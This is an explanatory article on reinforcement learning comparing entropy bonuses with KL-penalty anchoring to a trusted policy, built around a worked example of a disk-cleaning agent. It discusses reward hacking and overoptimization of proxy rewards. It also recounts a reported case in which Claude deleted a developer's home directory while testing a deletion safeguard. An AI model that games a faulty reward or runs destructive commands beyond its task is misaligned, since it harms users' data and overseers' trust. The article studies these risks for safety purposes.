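# Entropy bonuses versus anchoring to a trusted policy

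## What are an entropy bonus and a trusted-policy anchor?

An entropy bonus and a trusted-policy anchor are terms that engineers add to the training objective of an agent to keep the agent from always choosing the highest-scoring action. Both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more. The entropy bonus adds reward when the agent spreads its choices over many actions. The anchor subtracts reward when the agent's choices move away from a fixed pattern of behaviour that people already consider acceptable. The two formulas look almost alike, and either can leave the agent acting partly at random and scoring slightly below the maximum.

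### Policies and proxy rewards

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a machine that presses the left of two buttons 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time has the policy (0.9, 0.1). A language model is also a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to any prompt.

Developers can rarely express what they want as a number, so they train on a stand-in called the proxy reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists its usual sources as human annotations, labels from another AI system, and programs that check the output. Some developers train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this model, too, is "always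 a proxy" for the preferences behind it.

A proxy reward can be wrong about many outputs and still be useful. The dangerous error is giving a bad output a higher proxy reward than the truly best output, a condition that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states as an inequality. An agent that maximizes the proxy will then pass over the best output and may well choose the bad one.

This may not show early in training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, high proxy scores at first go along with real quality, but this stops once the policy produces outputs unlike those used to build the proxy, and superficial features then dominate the score. The survey treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Overoptimization means pushing the proxy so far that the true goal gets worse. *Optimizing the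 Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) offers a practical sign of it, which is that the proxy score rises from one training step to the next while an independent assessment of the task falls. This sign can miss exploits that are present from the beginning or that raise the score without changing quality.

Making the learner more capable does not solve the problem. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives the example of a learner that plays video games for points. If it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that its programmers cared about. A more capable learner is better at finding such glitches.

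Plain maximization makes matters worse because it is all-or-nothing. If one output has the highest reward, Korbak and colleagues show, the policy that maximizes expected reward puts its entire probability on that output. When the top score is an error, the agent makes that error every time. (They count the collapse as a fault even when the reward is perfect, since a language model that can produce only one text is a poor language model.)

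### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures, in nats, how spread out a policy's choices are. To compute it, multiply each action's probability by the natural logarithm of that probability, add up the results and flip the sign:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that policy π gives to action a, and entropy is in nats because the logarithm is natural. For the two-button machine, the policy (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693 nats, the maximum for two actions. The policy (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats, and a policy that always presses the same button has zero entropy. The maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of actions (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), so 1,000 actions allow at most 6.91 nats.

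KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, again in nats. In what follows it always runs from the agent's policy π to a reference policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / π₀(a)]

Suppose the reference policy is (0.9, 0.1) and the agent's policy is (0.5, 0.5). The left button contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.294 and the right button contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.805, for a total divergence of 0.511 nats. An agent that copies the reference exactly has a divergence of zero. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies, and measuring from the reference to the agent gives 0.368 nats instead.

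The table applies both measures to four policies.

| Agent's policy (left, right) | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from (0.9, 0.1) (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.325 | 1.758 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2.303 |

The second and third rows have the same entropy, although one machine nearly always presses left and the other nearly always presses right. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which buttons they belong to. KL divergence compares the probabilities button by button, so its values for the two machines are very different.

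A reference policy is the policy the divergence is measured against, and it need not be a good one. It can even be the uniform policy, which gives every available action the same probability. A trusted policy is a reference policy that people chose because they believe its behaviour to be acceptably safe. Anchoring means penalizing or limiting departure from a fixed trusted policy.

### The two objectives

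Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, set the two objectives side by side. For a single decision, the one with an entropy bonus is expected reward plus weighted entropy:

E[r(a)] + β H(π)

and the one with an anchor is expected reward minus weighted divergence:

E[r(a)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

E[r(a)] is the average reward when the agent draws its actions from π. In training, r is the proxy reward, because the true reward is unavailable. For tasks with many steps, the objective sums rewards over time and applies the extra term at every step. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives this version for the KL penalty.

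The penalty weight β > 0, often called the temperature, converts nats into units of reward. At β = 0.1, an agent that moves from the reference (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 0.511, or about 0.05, so the move is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward by more than that. Notation varies between papers. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses the inverse, η = 1/β, so a smaller η means a stronger penalty.

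Engineers mostly use an entropy bonus to promote exploration, which means keeping the agent trying actions it might otherwise abandon too early. The KL penalty is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned raw language models into assistants. The reference policy in that case is the model before this training. *Advantage Matching* credits the penalty with reducing overoptimization.

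For a single decision, both objectives have an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the one for the KL penalty in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, so the proof adds that condition with a multiplier λ and sets the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

r(a) − β (ln [π(a)/π₀(a)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives ln π(a) = ln π₀(a) + r(a)/β + a constant that is the same for every action. Exponentiating both sides leaves

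π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to": compute the right-hand side for every action, then divide by the total. With an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, the same steps go through without π₀, and the result is

π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/β)

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents both solutions, which are called Boltzmann policies. In tasks with many steps, an action's long-run value replaces its immediate reward.

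Korbak and colleagues interpret the anchored solution as Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence. The reference policy is the starting belief, exp(r(a)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimal policy is the updated belief. An action that is very improbable under the reference policy therefore needs a very high reward to become likely.

In the two-button example, suppose the left button earns 0, the right button earns 1, and the trusted policy is still (0.9, 0.1). At β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the weight of the right button by exp(2), about 7.4. An agent with an entropy bonus then presses right 88% of the time, and an anchored agent 45% of the time. At β = 10, these figures fall to 52% and 11%, so the first agent presses the two buttons almost equally often and the second stays close to the trusted policy. At β = 0.1, both agents press right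 more than 99.9% of the time, because both terms are small relative to the reward.

A weak penalty thus leaves the agent exposed to errors in the reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares a model trained on a proxy reward with one trained on the true reward, both under a KL penalty, and finds that the effect of using the proxy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

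### Mild optimization

Safety researchers had separately wanted a way to achieve mild optimization, also called soft optimization, which means pursuing a goal only to a limited degree so that errors in the goal do limited harm. Taylor and colleagues describe it as getting a system to "not try so hard". Setting a modest goal does not ensure this. In their example, a system told to make just 1,000 paperclips spends every resource it has on making certain that the count is right. Accepting any plan that is good enough does not ensure it either. If the system must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physics allows, which meets the requirement. Taylor and colleagues see more promise in quantilizers, agents that sample from the best-scoring fraction of a reference distribution instead of taking the best action. But they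 call the field wide open, partly because nobody has a settled way to measure how hard a system is optimizing. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty are natural candidates for mild optimization because both are easy to write down and stop the agent short of full maximization.

### An agent that frees disk space

Tidying a computer is a good test for them because a harmless request can easily lead to ruinous commands. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a coding agent, lists "clean the folder" among the instructions that can mask data-destroying operations. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his 700 GB home directory in roughly this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. He had asked Anthropic's Claude for a script to delete the temporary files that his AI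 agents left behind. Claude tried to delete the real directory to check that a safeguard would block the attempt, and the safeguard failed. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reports that the temporary files survived. This was a botched test and had nothing to do with maximizing a reward, so it shows only that an agent can run such commands during a routine job.

One remedy for a faulty reward is to repair it. OpenAI did this for its coding agent by simulating a user who made conflicting edits during training and rewarding the agent when it did not revert them. An entropy bonus or an anchor leaves the faulty reward in place and changes how strongly the agent optimizes for it.

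A simple example lets us calculate the effect of each method. An operator tells an agent to free disk space, and the agent must choose one of 1,000 commands. Of these, 100 are harmless, such as emptying caches or compressing old logs, and each has a proxy reward of 0.5. The other 900 destroy data that somebody needs, but each has a proxy reward of 1 because the proxy measures only how much space a command frees. An agent that simply maximizes the proxy will therefore always destroy data.

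The operator also has a trusted policy, copied from the habits of careful administrators. It gives the destructive commands a total probability of one in a million, or roughly one in a billion each, and spreads the rest evenly over the harmless commands, at just under 1% each. The operator leaves the proxy unchanged and can add one term to the objective, either an entropy bonus or an anchor to the trusted policy. The operator needs to know which of the two protects the data.

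## How are the two penalties related?

An entropy bonus is an anchor to the uniform policy. The operator in the disk-space example is therefore choosing between two reference policies, one that picks commands uniformly at random and one that copies careful administrators. Three identities prove this equivalence and separate out the part of an anchor that depends on the trusted policy.

### An entropy bonus as an anchor

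With N actions, the uniform policy U gives each a probability of 1/N. Putting this into the formula for KL divergence gives

KL(π‖U) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / (1/N)] = ln N − H(π)

because the probabilities sum to one and ln N comes out of the sum. For the two-button policy (0.9, 0.1), this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. Multiplying by β and rearranging yields the first identity:

E[r(a)] + β H(π) = E[r(a)] − β KL(π‖U) + β ln N

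The last term is the same for every policy. With 1,000 commands and β = 0.25, it adds 1.73 to every score, and the ranking of the policies does not change. (It can matter when an agent's choices affect how many more decisions it gets to make.)

Researchers use this identity in both directions. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, use a KL penalty throughout and note that a uniform reference policy reproduces the usual entropy bonus up to a constant. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, also use a uniform reference policy to recover the objective of soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm with an entropy bonus. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (2020) starts from soft actor-critic and replaces its entropy term with a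 penalty for departing from a learned distribution over actions.

Galashov and colleagues accept the usual reasons for an entropy bonus but find the uniform policy a less obvious target when there are many possible actions. They were concerned with how fast agents learn. The disk-space example adds a safety reason to doubt the uniform policy, since 900 of the 1,000 commands destroy data.

### What the trusted policy contributes

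The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the anchor also splits into two parts:

−β KL(π‖π₀) = β H(π) + β E[ln π₀(a)]

Every anchor therefore contains a complete entropy bonus. The rest of the anchor is the average log-probability that the trusted policy gives to the agent's actions, and only this part depends on which policy people trust. Galashov and colleagues likewise describe the trusted policy as acting like an additional reward that steers the agent, while the entropy inside the KL term discourages the agent from always doing the same thing.

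The two-button policies (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same entropy, so only the average log-probability separates them. Under the reference (0.9, 0.1), that average is −0.325 for the first policy and −2.083 for the second.

In the disk-space example, the two parts have opposite effects. Moving from the trusted policy to the uniform one raises the entropy from 4.6 to 6.9 nats, which the entropy part rewards, but it also lowers the average log-probability from −4.6 to −19.0. The drop outweighs the entropy gain and leaves a divergence of 12.1 nats, so the anchor protects the data even though it contains an entropy bonus.

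The split also explains why the choice of reference policy affects exploration. According to Rudner and colleagues, a uniform reference encourages exploration generally, while a non-uniform one discourages it where the reference policy has little spread and encourages it where the spread is wide.

### Moving the trusted policy into the reward

The average log-probability is an average over the agent's own actions, just as expected reward is. The two can therefore merge into a single adjusted reward r̃:

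E[r(a)] − β KL(π‖π₀) = E[r̃(a)] + β H(π), where r̃(a) = r(a) + β ln π₀(a)

This third identity turns any anchored problem into an entropy-bonus problem with a different reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) uses it to assume a uniform reference policy without loss of generality, since any other reference policy can be included in the reward.

For the disk-space agent, the trusted policy gives each harmless command a log-probability of −4.6 and each destructive command −20.6. At β = 0.25, the adjusted reward is 0.5 − 1.15 = −0.65 for a harmless command and 1 − 5.15 = −4.15 for a destructive one. An agent trained on these adjusted rewards with an ordinary entropy bonus behaves exactly like the anchored agent.

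The choice between the two terms still matters, because making them equivalent requires changing the reward, and calculating that change requires the trusted policy's probability for every command. If an operator adds an entropy bonus without changing the proxy, the objective contains none of this information. The adjustment also grows with the penalty weight β, so a reward adjusted for one value of β is wrong for another. If the trusted policy gives an action zero probability, the adjusted reward is minus infinity, which effectively bans the action.

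### Results for the disk-space agent

As before, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β). Schulman and colleagues also show that the objective falls below its maximum by β times the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the optimal one.

Applied to the 1,000 commands, the solution reduces to one line. The gap in proxy reward between destructive and harmless commands is 0.5, so

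destructive : harmless = (the same ratio under the reference policy) × exp(0.5/β)

The exponential factor is the same for both agents. The only difference is the ratio it multiplies, which is 9 to 1 under the uniform policy and about 1 to 1,000,000 under the trusted policy.

| Penalty weight β | Factor exp(0.5/β) | Destructive share, entropy bonus | Destructive share, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 90% | 1 in a million |
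| 1 | 1.65 | 93.7% | 1.6 in a million |
| 0.25 | 7.39 | 98.5% | 7.4 in a million |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99.9% | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | 2.2% |
| 0.03 | 17.3 million | over 99.99% | 95% |

No value of β brings the entropy-bonus agent below 90%, because strengthening the bonus moves it towards random choice, and a random command is usually destructive. Strengthening the anchor instead moves the agent towards a rate of one destructive command in a million.

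The anchor's protection also fails abruptly when β gets too small. Because β sits inside an exponential, the share of destructive commands rises from 2.2% to 95% as β falls from 0.05 to 0.03, passing one half at about 0.036. An operator who tested the agent only at β = 0.1 would see a destructive command about once in 6,700 decisions and might not suspect how close that setting was to the range where the protection fails.

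### Dependence on how the actions are listed

The 90% figure comes from counting commands, and the count is partly arbitrary. Suppose the developer lists each harmless command ten times, perhaps because each has ten equivalent spellings. The list now has 1,000 harmless entries and 900 destructive ones. Although no command has become safer, the uniform policy's destructive share falls from 90% to 47%, and at β = 0.25 the entropy-bonus agent's share falls from 98.5% to 87%.

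The anchored agent does not change. The ten copies of a harmless command split the probability that the administrators gave to the original, so the ratio under the trusted policy is still about 1 to 1,000,000.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the effect in a simulated building with four rooms. The agent started in the bottom right corner and earned a reward only at the top left. It could move up, down, left or right, but the researchers listed "right" many times in its set of actions. As they added copies, a soft actor-critic agent stopped reaching the goal and stayed near its starting point. They then treated all actions that lead to the same next state as one action when computing the bonus, and an agent trained this way reached the goal.

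The remedy would remove the duplicates from the operator's list, but it would not make the entropy bonus safe. The 900 commands that destroy different files lead to 900 different states, so the uniform policy would again choose a destructive command 90% of the time.

Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) address a related problem in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*. The maximum entropy over N actions is ln N, so the same β has a stronger effect when there are more actions. They propose dividing β by ln N. This evens out the strength of the bonus, but the bonus still pulls the agent towards the uniform policy over whatever actions the developer listed.

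### The same problem with continuous actions

When an agent chooses from a continuous range, such as the force of a motor, there are no actions to count, but the choice of coordinates has a similar effect. The entropy of a continuous distribution replaces the sum with an integral, −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx. A uniform choice of position along one metre has an entropy of 0 nats if x is in metres and ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats if x is in centimetres.

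*Maximum Entropy* (2009) describes the physicist E. T. Jaynes's remedy of dividing p(x) inside the logarithm by a reference density m(x). The result is a KL divergence with its sign reversed. Its value does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. A continuous entropy bonus therefore always involves a reference, even if the developer never deliberately chose one.

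Changing the units of the actions is often harmless. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that rescaling every action by a fixed factor only adds a constant to the entropy. But Mohammadpour and colleagues identify a case where this constant causes trouble. Soft actor-critic can adjust β automatically to reach a target entropy, and a common rule sets the target at −1 nat per action dimension. If the action must lie between −0.005 and 0.005, the highest possible entropy is ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6 nats, so the agent can never reach the target and the algorithm raises β without limit.

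A nonlinear change of scale has larger effects. Many robot controllers draw a number from an unbounded bell curve, then squash it into the range the motor accepts. He and colleagues trained such controllers to make a simulated leg with 80 muscles walk, varying only the entropy bonus. When they measured entropy before the squashing, 71% of muscle commands ended up within 5% of a limit, compared with 30% without a bonus and 19% when they measured entropy after the squashing.

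A bonus computed before the squashing always rewards a wider bell curve, and a wide curve puts most of its samples far out, where the squashing piles them up at the limits. A bonus computed after the squashing rewards an even spread over the permitted range and pulls the centre of the curve inward. The figures are averages over three training runs. The centres of the curves followed the same order in a second task with a simulated dog.

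Developers disagree on which version to use. According to He and colleagues, many implementations of proximal policy optimization, a standard training algorithm, measure entropy before the squashing, while soft actor-critic measures it afterwards. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the two versions as alternative settings of one algorithm. The first identity applies only when entropy is measured after the squashing, which bounds the range, because no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded range.

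### The previous policy as a reference

Many algorithms use a KL term that measures divergence from the policy at the previous training step or shortly before it, rather than from a uniform or trusted policy. This keeps each update small, because large updates can make learning unstable. These are called trust-region methods, but "trust" here refers to the size of an update, not to whether the behaviour is safe.

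In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) distinguish a previous-step reference from a uniform one and from one that encodes knowledge about good behaviour. They write that a previous-step reference limits the change at each iteration but "does not necessarily constrain the final solution". Galashov and colleagues set a stricter condition, that a KL penalty counts as a true trust region only if the penalized and unpenalized objectives have the same stopping points. An anchor violates this condition by design, because it is meant to change where training ends.

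Small updates can carry the disk-space agent far from the trusted policy. Suppose it starts at the trusted policy with β = 0.25, solves each update exactly, and uses the result as the reference for the next update. Each update multiplies the ratio of destructive to harmless commands by exp(2), or 7.39. After k updates, its policy is the same as if it had been anchored to the trusted policy throughout with a penalty weight of 0.25/k. The destructive share is 2.2% after five updates, 55% after seven and 99.8% after ten. No single update moves the policy more than 0.46 nats from its predecessor, but the tenth policy is 13.8 nats from the trusted one.

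| Reference policy | Usual purpose | Destructive share at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Exploration | 98.5% |
| Previous step | Stable learning | 99.8% after ten updates from the trusted policy |
| Fixed trusted policy | Staying close to acceptable behaviour | 7.4 in a million |

The word "fixed" in the last row is essential, since a trusted policy that developers replace during training can drift in the same way.

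An objective can also contain both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. *Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) used an entropy bonus of weight τ to improve exploration and a KL penalty of weight λ to stabilize learning and permit faster updates. The reference policy π₀ was a lagged copy of the agent, roughly 100 training steps old. By the third identity, this combination is equivalent to an entropy bonus of weight τ + λ with the reward r(a) + λ ln π₀(a).

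In Nachum and colleagues' experiments on simulated control tasks, loosening the limit on divergence made learning less stable and eventually lowered the reward. The entropy bonus had a marginal effect at best, and many of the best results came from runs without it. The researchers suspect this is because their tasks demanded little exploration. The results also somewhat overstate how well the method performs, because the researchers tuned the settings for each task and averaged the best four of five runs.

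Tirumala and colleagues likewise added an entropy bonus to a KL penalty and found that it improved performance on some tasks. However, the addition makes an agent less safe. If the disk-space agent has a fixed anchor of weight 0.25 and the operator adds an entropy bonus of the same weight, the destructive share rises from 7.4 in a million to 0.8%, about a thousandfold. The bonus flattens the trusted policy, and most of the freed probability goes to commands that the administrators almost never use.

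## What does an entropy bonus achieve?

An entropy bonus does not protect the disk-space agent, but it is useful elsewhere. It keeps an agent trying new actions during training, can make the training problem easier to solve, and provably guards against a narrow class of errors in the reward. It can also do harm, mainly in tasks that require precise actions.

### Exploration

A reinforcement-learning agent learns only from the actions it tries. Many training methods sample a handful of actions, compare their rewards, and raise the probability of those that beat the average. If an agent samples eight actions per batch, an action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in about 0.8% of batches, and one with a probability of 1 in a million in about one batch out of 125,000. An agent that starts to strongly favour one action early in training is therefore unlikely to find out that an action it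 rarely tries is better.

The entropy bonus counteracts this. The derivative of entropy with respect to an action's probability is −ln π(a) − 1, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Adding a little probability therefore increases the bonus most for the actions the agent is least likely to take.

Without an entropy bonus, a language model trained to reason can lose most of its entropy early in training. Such a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program checks the result. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models on mathematics and programming problems with neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty towards the original model. In every run, entropy dropped steeply at the start and then kept falling towards zero, which researchers call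 entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The last 1,600 steps contributed less than 7% of the gain in accuracy.

Cui and colleagues found that one curve fits the relation between the two quantities:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. With the invented values a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 38% at 0.1 nats. Accuracy cannot exceed 40% in this example, because entropy cannot fall below zero. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

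The collapse follows from how training updates work. An action's advantage is the amount by which its reward beats the average. Raising the probability of a good action that is already likely narrows the policy, while raising that of a good but rare action widens it. For a basic training algorithm with learning rate η, and with a separate adjustable score for every action, Cui and colleagues derive the approximate change in entropy over one step:

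change in H ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), π(a) A(a))

where A(a) is the advantage and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likely actions tend to be the good ones. A capable model's likely answers mostly are good, so the covariance stays positive and entropy keeps falling. A few tokens do most of the damage. In the first training step of one model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to an imbalance between updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it.

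### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

The fitted curve suggests that a model gains accuracy by giving up entropy and stops improving when it has none left to give up. Cui and colleagues caution that the curve may not be universal, and it describes only runs without intervention. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training maintains entropy in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They measured a model's entropy before training, then applied an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below that level, strengthening the bonus until entropy recovered. Entropy dipped, recovered and then stayed near its starting value. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then levelled off.

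A model can therefore gain accuracy without a lasting loss of entropy, although this test used only one 7-billion-parameter model. Jin and colleagues also found that entropy alone does not reliably predict performance. Its rank correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a programming benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following test.

Later work supports keeping entropy up during training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) compared several algorithms and found that accuracy rose with a model's cumulative entropy over training. Runs that differed in entropy only in the final steps performed about equally well. This matters for safety because an engineer can use an entropy bonus early to encourage exploration and remove it before deployment, so the finished agent does not have to act randomly.

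Petrenko and colleagues traced part of the problem of entropy collapse to rounding errors in a common 16-bit number format. Many algorithms limit how far one update can change a token's probability, and the rounding errors make promising tokens reach the upper limit too soon. Fixing these errors was enough to set a record on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, with 79% on its normal test set and 71% on its harder one. Collapse still happens in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring.

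A plain entropy bonus is a crude way to maintain entropy in language models. Cui and colleagues found that weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other methods. A KL penalty towards the original model also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy. They had more success when they penalized only the few tokens with the highest covariance, using a KL penalty towards the policy that had generated the latest training samples. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

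The plain bonus pulls a language model toward a uniform policy, which is a problem because almost every token in its huge vocabulary would be nonsense at any given step. *PAEC* (2026) notes that raising entropy everywhere can move probability onto these unlikely tokens. According to *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), useful uncertainty is concentrated at particular positions. It found higher entropy at words that connect steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and where models check their own work. In line with this, PAEC applies its bonus mainly at positions likely to affect later reasoning, and it outperformed a bonus applied everywhere on average across five mathematics benchmarks.

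These experiments mostly use rewards that a program can verify, which Cui and colleagues chose to avoid reward hacking. When the reward is a faulty proxy, an agent that explores better also finds the faults sooner. If the disk-space agent starts from the trusted policy and draws eight commands at a time, it will try a destructive command about once in 125,000 batches, so it may finish training without learning how highly the proxy scores such commands. With a strong entropy bonus, it would soon try them all.

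### Smoother optimization

A bonus can also help an agent that has already tried the better action. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) showed that training can be difficult even when we know exactly which small change to the policy would raise the reward fastest, because the objective can have flat regions and separate peaks.

The two-button machine has such a flat region. Suppose again that the left button earns 0 and the right button earns 1. Training adjusts a score θ, and the agent presses right with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p). This slope is 0.09 at p = 0.1 but about 0.001 at p = 0.001, so an agent that has drifted to the wrong button improves very slowly. An entropy bonus multiplies the slope by 1 + β ln[(1 − p)/p]. With β = 0.5 and p = 0.001, the slope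 becomes about 4.5 times as steep, which is still nearly flat. The bonus is therefore more useful for keeping the agent out of the flat region than for helping it escape.

Ahmed and colleagues randomly perturbed the objective and plotted the results. They found that more entropy can smooth the objective, connect separate peaks, and allow larger training steps. The evidence was qualitative, and the effect appeared only in some environments.

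An agent may succeed only if it avoids a bad peak. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a task in which an agent had to reach a goal behind a wall. Soft actor-critic, which has an entropy bonus, found a way around the wall, while proximal policy optimization got stuck. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

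### Robustness to errors in the reward

The benefit most relevant to safety is robustness to changes in the reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that training with an entropy bonus in effect prepares an agent for an adversary who can change the reward within certain limits. The agent's reward plus the bonus equals the reward it would receive under the worst change allowed.

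For one choice from a finite list of actions, let r be the training reward, r̃ the changed reward, and d(a) = r(a) − r̃(a) the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action a. The permitted changes are those that satisfy

Σ exp(d(a)/β) ≤ 1

and the theorem becomes

minimum of E[r̃(a)] over all permitted r̃ = E[r(a)] + β H(π)

The adversary's best choice is r̃(a) = r(a) − β ln π(a), which meets the limit exactly because the probabilities sum to one. In tasks with many steps, the limit applies to a sum over the steps, averaged over the situations that the agent encounters. (Eysenbach and Levine use β = 1 and state the limit with a positive constant ε. The version here sets ε to zero, as Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) do in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. A positive ε permits more changes but lowers the guaranteed reward by βε.)

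Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the theorem with two actions that earn 2 and 1. At β = 1, the best policy takes the better action 73.1% of the time. Its expected reward is 1.731 and its entropy is 0.582 nats, so the theorem guarantees an expected reward of at least 2.313 under every permitted change. The worst permitted change sets both rewards to 2.313. An agent that always takes the better action is guaranteed only 2, because the adversary can leave that action's reward almost unchanged and raise the other.

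The guarantee of 2.313 is higher than either of the original rewards because the adversary can only raise rewards. Every term in the sum is positive and the terms must add up to at most 1, so with two or more actions every d(a) must be negative. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the theorem in this form does not protect against a reward that turns out lower than expected, and that even the original reward is outside the permitted set. For the disk-space agent, the dangerous error is a proxy that overrates 900 commands, but the theorem does not cover a proxy that overrates even one.

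### How the reference policy changes the guarantee

Brekelmans and colleagues obtain a more useful guarantee by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty. The limit on the adversary becomes

Σ π₀(a) exp(d(a)/β) ≤ 1

and the guaranteed reward becomes E[r(a)] − β KL(π‖π₀). With a uniform reference policy, the agent's behaviour stays the same as with an entropy bonus, but the guarantee falls by the constant β ln N. In the two-action example, it drops from 2.313 to 1.620. In return, the permitted set now includes the original reward, and the adversary may lower some rewards if it raises others. The worst change lowers the better action's reward from 2 to 1.620 and raises the other from 1 to 1.620.

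The new limit also shows how large an error the guarantee can cover. If a group of actions has total probability p under the reference policy, an adversary that lowers all their rewards equally must lower them by less than β ln(1/p). At β = 0.25, the limit for the 900 destructive commands is 0.026 under the uniform policy and 3.45 under the trusted one.

Suppose a destructive command is really worth 0 instead of the 1 that the proxy assigns. With the trusted policy as the reference, the guarantee covers this error as long as harmless commands are worth slightly more than their proxy reward (0.000014 is enough). With the uniform policy, the guarantee doesn't cover the error unless β is raised to just above 9.5 and harmless commands are worth far more than the proxy assigns. If a destructive command is really worth −10, the error is too large for either reference policy at β = 0.25.

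An operator could in principle get the required protection by choosing a different training reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of possible rewards, some training reward makes an entropy-bonus agent optimal against the worst of them. But that training reward is the logarithm of the optimal policy's probabilities, so the operator must find that policy first.

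A similar theorem covers changes in the environment, such as an obstacle that was absent during training, but it requires training on a more pessimistic reward, which can be hard to calculate. In simulations, Eysenbach and Levine trained robot arms with and without an entropy bonus to insert a peg into a hole, then moved the hole in the most damaging direction. When the hole moved 1.5 to 2 centimetres, only the agent with the bonus still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the goal. With larger shifts, both agents failed. Having several ways to succeed is valuable, but whether it makes an agent safe depends on what else the agent does at random.

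### Tasks that need precise actions

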